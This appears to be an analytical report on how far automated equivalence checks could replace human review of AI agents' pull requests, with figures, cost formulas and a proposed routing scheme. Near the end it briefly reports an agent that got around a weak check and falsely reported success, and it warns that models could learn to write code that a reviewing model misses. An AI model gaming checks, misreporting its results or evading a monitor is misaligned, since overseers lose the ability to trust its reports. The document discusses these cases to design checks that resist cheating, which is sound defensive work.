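The 90% figure is a guess based on older results. GPT-4o changed behavior in 18.6% of Dristi and Dwyer's refactorings, while the models in *Articulate but Wrong* did so in 7.0% of ordinary snippets. Agents that can run tests should do at least as well as the better of these results, but their tasks are larger.

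The 50% figure is more uncertain. Someya and colleagues could fully explain about half of their pairs of equivalent methods, but only by using extra operations that one of them had worked out by hand. AI-written proofs could raise the share well above 50%, at least for code that someone has described mathematically.

The 80% for docs and test is a compromise between trusting the labels and trusting a small check on infrastructure code, in which only 7 of 20 pull requests of each kind matched their label. The values for build, ci and chore are little more than placeholders, but they hardly affect the total.

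Other defensible values could lower coverage to about 7% or raise it to about 27%. The low figure assumes that only 35% of docs and test pull requests are what they seem and that a machine can confirm 90% of those. It also assumes that 80% of the refactor group preserves behavior, that a machine can confirm a tenth of that, and that it can clear no build, ci or chore changes. The high figure uses generous values throughout.

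About three quarters of the 18.5% comes from documentation and tests, where a reviewer mainly needs to check which files and lines changed. Even if a machine could confirm every refactoring that preserved behavior, coverage would rise by less than four percentage points. For the mix of work in AIDev, a simple filter on files would therefore save more reading than a very good equivalence prover.

### The preserving parts of features and fixes

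Features and bug fixes make up 67.1% of the pull requests. An equivalence check can't clear these pull requests in full, but a tool could separate out the lines that only refactor and check those.

This estimate assumes that reading effort is proportional to the number of lines. Niu and colleagues attributed about 9.4% of added lines to refactoring alone, and Herbold and colleagues found that refactorings made up 3.7% of changed production lines in bug-fixing commits. Applying the first figure to features and the second to fixes, refactoring accounts for 4.9% of all reading. If a machine can confirm half of that, the total rises by about 2.5 percentage points to 21%. This is probably a little high, because Niu and colleagues' figure also includes commits that only refactored code.

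A check could also confirm that a new feature doesn't change any other behavior. The reviewer would then worry less about side effects but would still read the same lines, so the 21% doesn't include this benefit.

### The most a fixed team can gain

Amdahl's law (1967) describes the limit on how much faster a computer can finish a job when only part of the work can be split among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the work that needs fresh human thought corresponds to the part that can't be split.

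The same reasoning works for review. Let p be the share of review effort that becomes free. Reviews that used to take a team 100 hours now take 100 × (1 − p) hours. With the same staff, the team can therefore oversee at most

1 / (1 − p)

times as much work of the same kind. If every change takes equal effort, clearing all refactor, perf and style changes gives 1.09 times as much. Adding docs and test gives 1.37, and adding build, ci and chore gives 1.49. The 21% estimate gives 1.27.

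These gains are small compared with the growth in code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that commits rise by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also use interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. If review effort grew at the same rate, a fixed team could keep up only if equivalence checks removed 29%, 58% or 64% of the review work, respectively. Clearing every pull request that might preserve behavior would remove enough work to offset the growth from autocomplete, but not the growth with either kind of agent.

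### When some changes take more effort than others

Suppose a behavior-preserving change takes r times as much effort to review as any other change, and p is now the share of changes instead of the share of effort. The limit becomes

1 + r × p / (1 − p).

If refactor, perf and style changes each take twice as much effort to review as other changes, clearing them with equivalence checks lets a team oversee 1.18 times as much work, compared with 1.09 times if all changes take equal effort. If they take half as much effort as other changes, the figure is 1.05.

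Some evidence suggests that refactorings take more effort to review than other changes. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen, 2022) compared 5,505 refactoring reviews from OpenStack, a large open-source cloud project, with an equal number of other reviews. The refactoring reviews took significantly longer to resolve and typically led to more discussion. But resolution time runs from submission to decision, so it includes days when nobody looked at the change. The researchers also selected refactorings with "refactor" in both the title and the description, which may favor large changes.

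For agents' pull requests, the number of human review comments is a rough measure of review effort. Rahman and colleagues report the average number for each agent and label. Averaged across agents, weighted by their number of pull requests, this comes to about 0.45 comments per refactoring, 0.37 per feature, 0.34 per fix and 0.15 per test change. Refactor, perf and style account for 9.8% of human comments, compared with 8.4% of pull requests. Adding docs and test raises the share of comments to 26%, and adding build, ci and chore as well raises it to 32%. Weighting by comments rather than by pull requests therefore barely changes the estimate.

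A different mix of work would have a much larger effect on how much review equivalence checks could replace. Suppose a team spends 1,000 hours a year on review, 84 of them on refactorings. It then has agents port a program to another language, and reviewing the port would take another 1,000 hours. If equivalence checks could verify the port and all the refactorings, they would replace 1,084 of the 2,000 hours, or 54%, and the team could oversee 2.2 times as much work. It would still spend 916 hours reviewing everything else. *The Novelty Bottleneck* uses Gustafson's law to make this point, arguing that extra capacity is better used to do more routine work in the same time than to finish a fixed job faster.

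A machine may also fail to settle the whole port. The Rust version of Bun passed all its tests and still had 19 regressions.

### How much review agents' changes get now

Equivalence checks can save review time only on changes that people would otherwise review. Rahman and colleagues found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of AIDev's labeled pull requests, and on 98.2% of Codex's. They warn that counting comments misses a lot of review, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything.

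*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted review activity in the same 33,596 pull requests. Of these, 61.4% had no review activity, 22.7% had only AI reviewers, and 15.9% had at least one human reviewer. Even among the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something.

The low share of pull requests with human reviewers seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. In projects with pull requests by both agents and people, Duma and colleagues' counts show human reviewers on 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. Where nobody reads the changes, equivalence checks would add protection but save no review time.

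Newer data suggest that there is now more human review for equivalence checks to replace. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for people's pull requests. But in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for people's pull requests. Whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's, or less, depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

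*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of back-and-forth for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### What acceptance rates add

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, looked at 7,156 closed agent pull requests that had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Acceptance depended a lot on the type of task:

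| Label | Accepted |
|---|---|
| chore | 84.0% |
| docs | 82.1% |
| refactor | 71.2% |
| feat | 66.1% |
| fix | 66.0% |
| test | 61.5% |
| perf | 55.4% |

Maintainers turned down 29% of the refactorings and 45% of the performance changes. If they cared only about preserving behavior, these two categories should have among the highest acceptance rates. Some of the rejected changes may have broken something, but a maintainer can also reject an equivalent change because it makes the code harder to read or isn't worth the trouble. An equivalence check leaves that decision to a person, so even a confirmed refactoring may still take a person time to review.

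Time to a decision is also a poor measure of review effort. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that maintainers merged agents' performance fixes after a median of 1.2 hours, while rejected ones stayed open for 24.3 hours. Over a third of the 480 rejections came within a day and without any human comment. Some of the slow rejections were pull requests that Devin had opened and then closed itself because they were inactive.

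Accepted refactorings can have problems that equivalence checks don't cover. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 322 of 438 agent refactorings. Of those, 129 added warnings from a code-quality checker, and 27 added warnings from a security checker.

Reviews also teach people the code. Agarwal and colleagues list knowledge transfer and team awareness among the purposes of review. If a machine clears every refactoring without human review, the team may over time lose track of where things are in the code.

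### Tools that set refactorings apart

Several tools are meant to save reviewers time by pointing out refactorings. Brito and Valente (2021) tested one, *RAID*, with eight developers at a company that makes software for musical products. When a programmer moves a function to another file, an ordinary diff shows every line as deleted in one place and added in another. RAID adds a button that opens the two copies side by side, with only the differing lines highlighted.

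Over three months, 84 of the company's 325 pull requests contained refactorings. RAID cut the median number of lines to review from 14.5 to 2 for moves and from 113 to 55 for extractions. But moves and extractions made up less than a tenth of the 685 refactorings RAID detected. Almost three quarters were signature changes, and developers clicked the button for only 13% of those. The study used lines to estimate effort, so we don't know how many minutes the developers saved or whether they missed more bugs.

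Most such tools also don't check that the refactoring is correct. AlOmar and colleagues criticize ReviewFactor, which separates five types of refactoring from other edits, for this. A reviewer who skips the edits it classifies as refactoring is trusting that the programmer made them correctly.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, measured time and errors directly. They gave 28 developers and students about 100 changed lines from a small arcade game, with three planted bugs. The changes included a refactoring and a new feature. Half of the reviewers received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the refactoring and the feature separately.

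| Result | Together | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds |
| Planted bugs found, in total | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms, in total | 6 | 1 |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Di Biase and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students did better on split changes and took about the same time.

So there's little evidence that separating refactorings saves time by itself, though with 14 people in each group, this experiment could have missed a modest effect. Reviewers also still had to read the refactoring. If a reliable check had let them skip it, they might have saved considerably more time.

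### Routing changes to a machine or a person

Ankit Jain, quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), would go much further than skipping review of refactorings. He argues that people shouldn't review code at all, since many already approve changes after barely skimming them. He would instead rely on layers of filters, such as fixed automatic checks, limits on what agents may do, and acceptance criteria that people write in advance. Fowler is uneasy about the idea that the code doesn't matter, and finds criteria in ordinary English wordy and ambiguous.

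Equivalence checks allow a more cautious rule, because they replace reading only where a machine has confirmed something definite:

1. The agent puts behavior-preserving edits in their own commits and labels them.
2. A machine that the agent can't influence runs the check that the maintainers have approved for that label.
3. If the machine confirms that behavior stayed the same, nobody has to read the commit for changes in behavior.
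4. If it finds a difference, or can't settle the question, the commit goes to a person.
5. People also read a random sample of the commits that the machine cleared.

A commit's label determines which check to run, but it is only a claim, so a commit labeled "refactor" is not presumed to preserve behavior if it fails the check. Even AIDev's labels are only claims, because a language model assigned them from titles and descriptions, as *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) explains.

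Horikawa and colleagues recommend that developers require separate commits for cleanup and use instruction files to tell agents not to refactor beyond the task. If a commit mixes cleanup with even one bug fix, a person has to review the whole commit.

A change that passes every differential test is hard to classify because passing doesn't prove equivalence. Under the strict rule, it counts as unsettled. A team could decide to accept such results for code where mistakes do little harm, but it should do so openly and know how often the tool misses a change in behavior.

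The check also has to be hard to cheat. Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark verifies that the agent didn't change the test files. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One agent got around a weak check and reported success. A faulty routine for deriving cryptographic keys also passed every proof because the specification didn't rule out the mistake, so people still have to review the specifications. A second AI model is a weaker safeguard than a proof checker because, as Trębacz warns, models could learn to write code that the reviewing model doesn't flag.

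When an automated check finds a difference in behavior, it can help the reviewer by showing an example. *ADAPT* (2026) presents an agent that reads a pull request and writes tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. The agent treats the new code's behavior as correct, so the tests show what changed but not whether the change was right.

Sending people only the changes that look risky from their title, size and author would be simpler, but it would not show that the other changes preserve behavior. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, could predict from such information which pull requests maintainers would accept, with F1 scores above 95%, but maintainers also accept changes that alter behavior. The researchers could predict the number of comments and the time to merge only modestly well,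 and they advise against letting such models make decisions.

### What a missed behavior change costs

Skipping a review is worthwhile only if the time saved is worth more than the bugs that the reviewer would have caught. Let c be the cost of reading a change, q the chance that a cleared change altered behavior, d the chance that a reader would notice, and L the loss if nobody does. Skipping pays when

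c > q × d × L.

Human reviewers miss many bugs, so skipping review does less harm than it might seem. In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, 28 reviewers had 84 chances in total to find a planted bug and succeeded 37 times, or 44%. The experiment was small and the reviewers barely knew the code, but the rate can serve as an example. Suppose also that reading a change takes 20 minutes and that a missed behavior change leads to 40 hours of repairs and apologies. Then skipping review saves time only if fewer than about 1.9% of the changes cleared by the equivalence check altered behavior.

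Suppose 1,000 agent pull requests have AIDev's mix, so 84 are labeled refactor, perf or style, and a tenth of those 84 changed behavior by mistake. A differential testing tool with SemaDiff's recall of 59% would catch about five of the mistakes and clear the other three or so, along with the 76 changes that did preserve behavior. Skipping review of all the cleared changes would save about 26 hours of reading. But a reader would have caught one or two of the missed mistakes, so skipping would lose about 60 hours on average. With these numbers, differential testing alone couldn't replace the reader, but a tool that caught nine in ten of the mistakes could.

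Audits can show whether a tool meets the standard. If reviewers carefully read 300 randomly chosen cleared changes and find no altered behavior, the true rate is probably below 1%, which would be good enough here. For code that handles payments or passwords, one missed change might take 4,000 hours to deal with instead of 40, and the rate would have to be below 0.02%. An audit would have to find no misses in about 16,000 cleared changes to show that, so this kind of code needs either a proof or a human reviewer.
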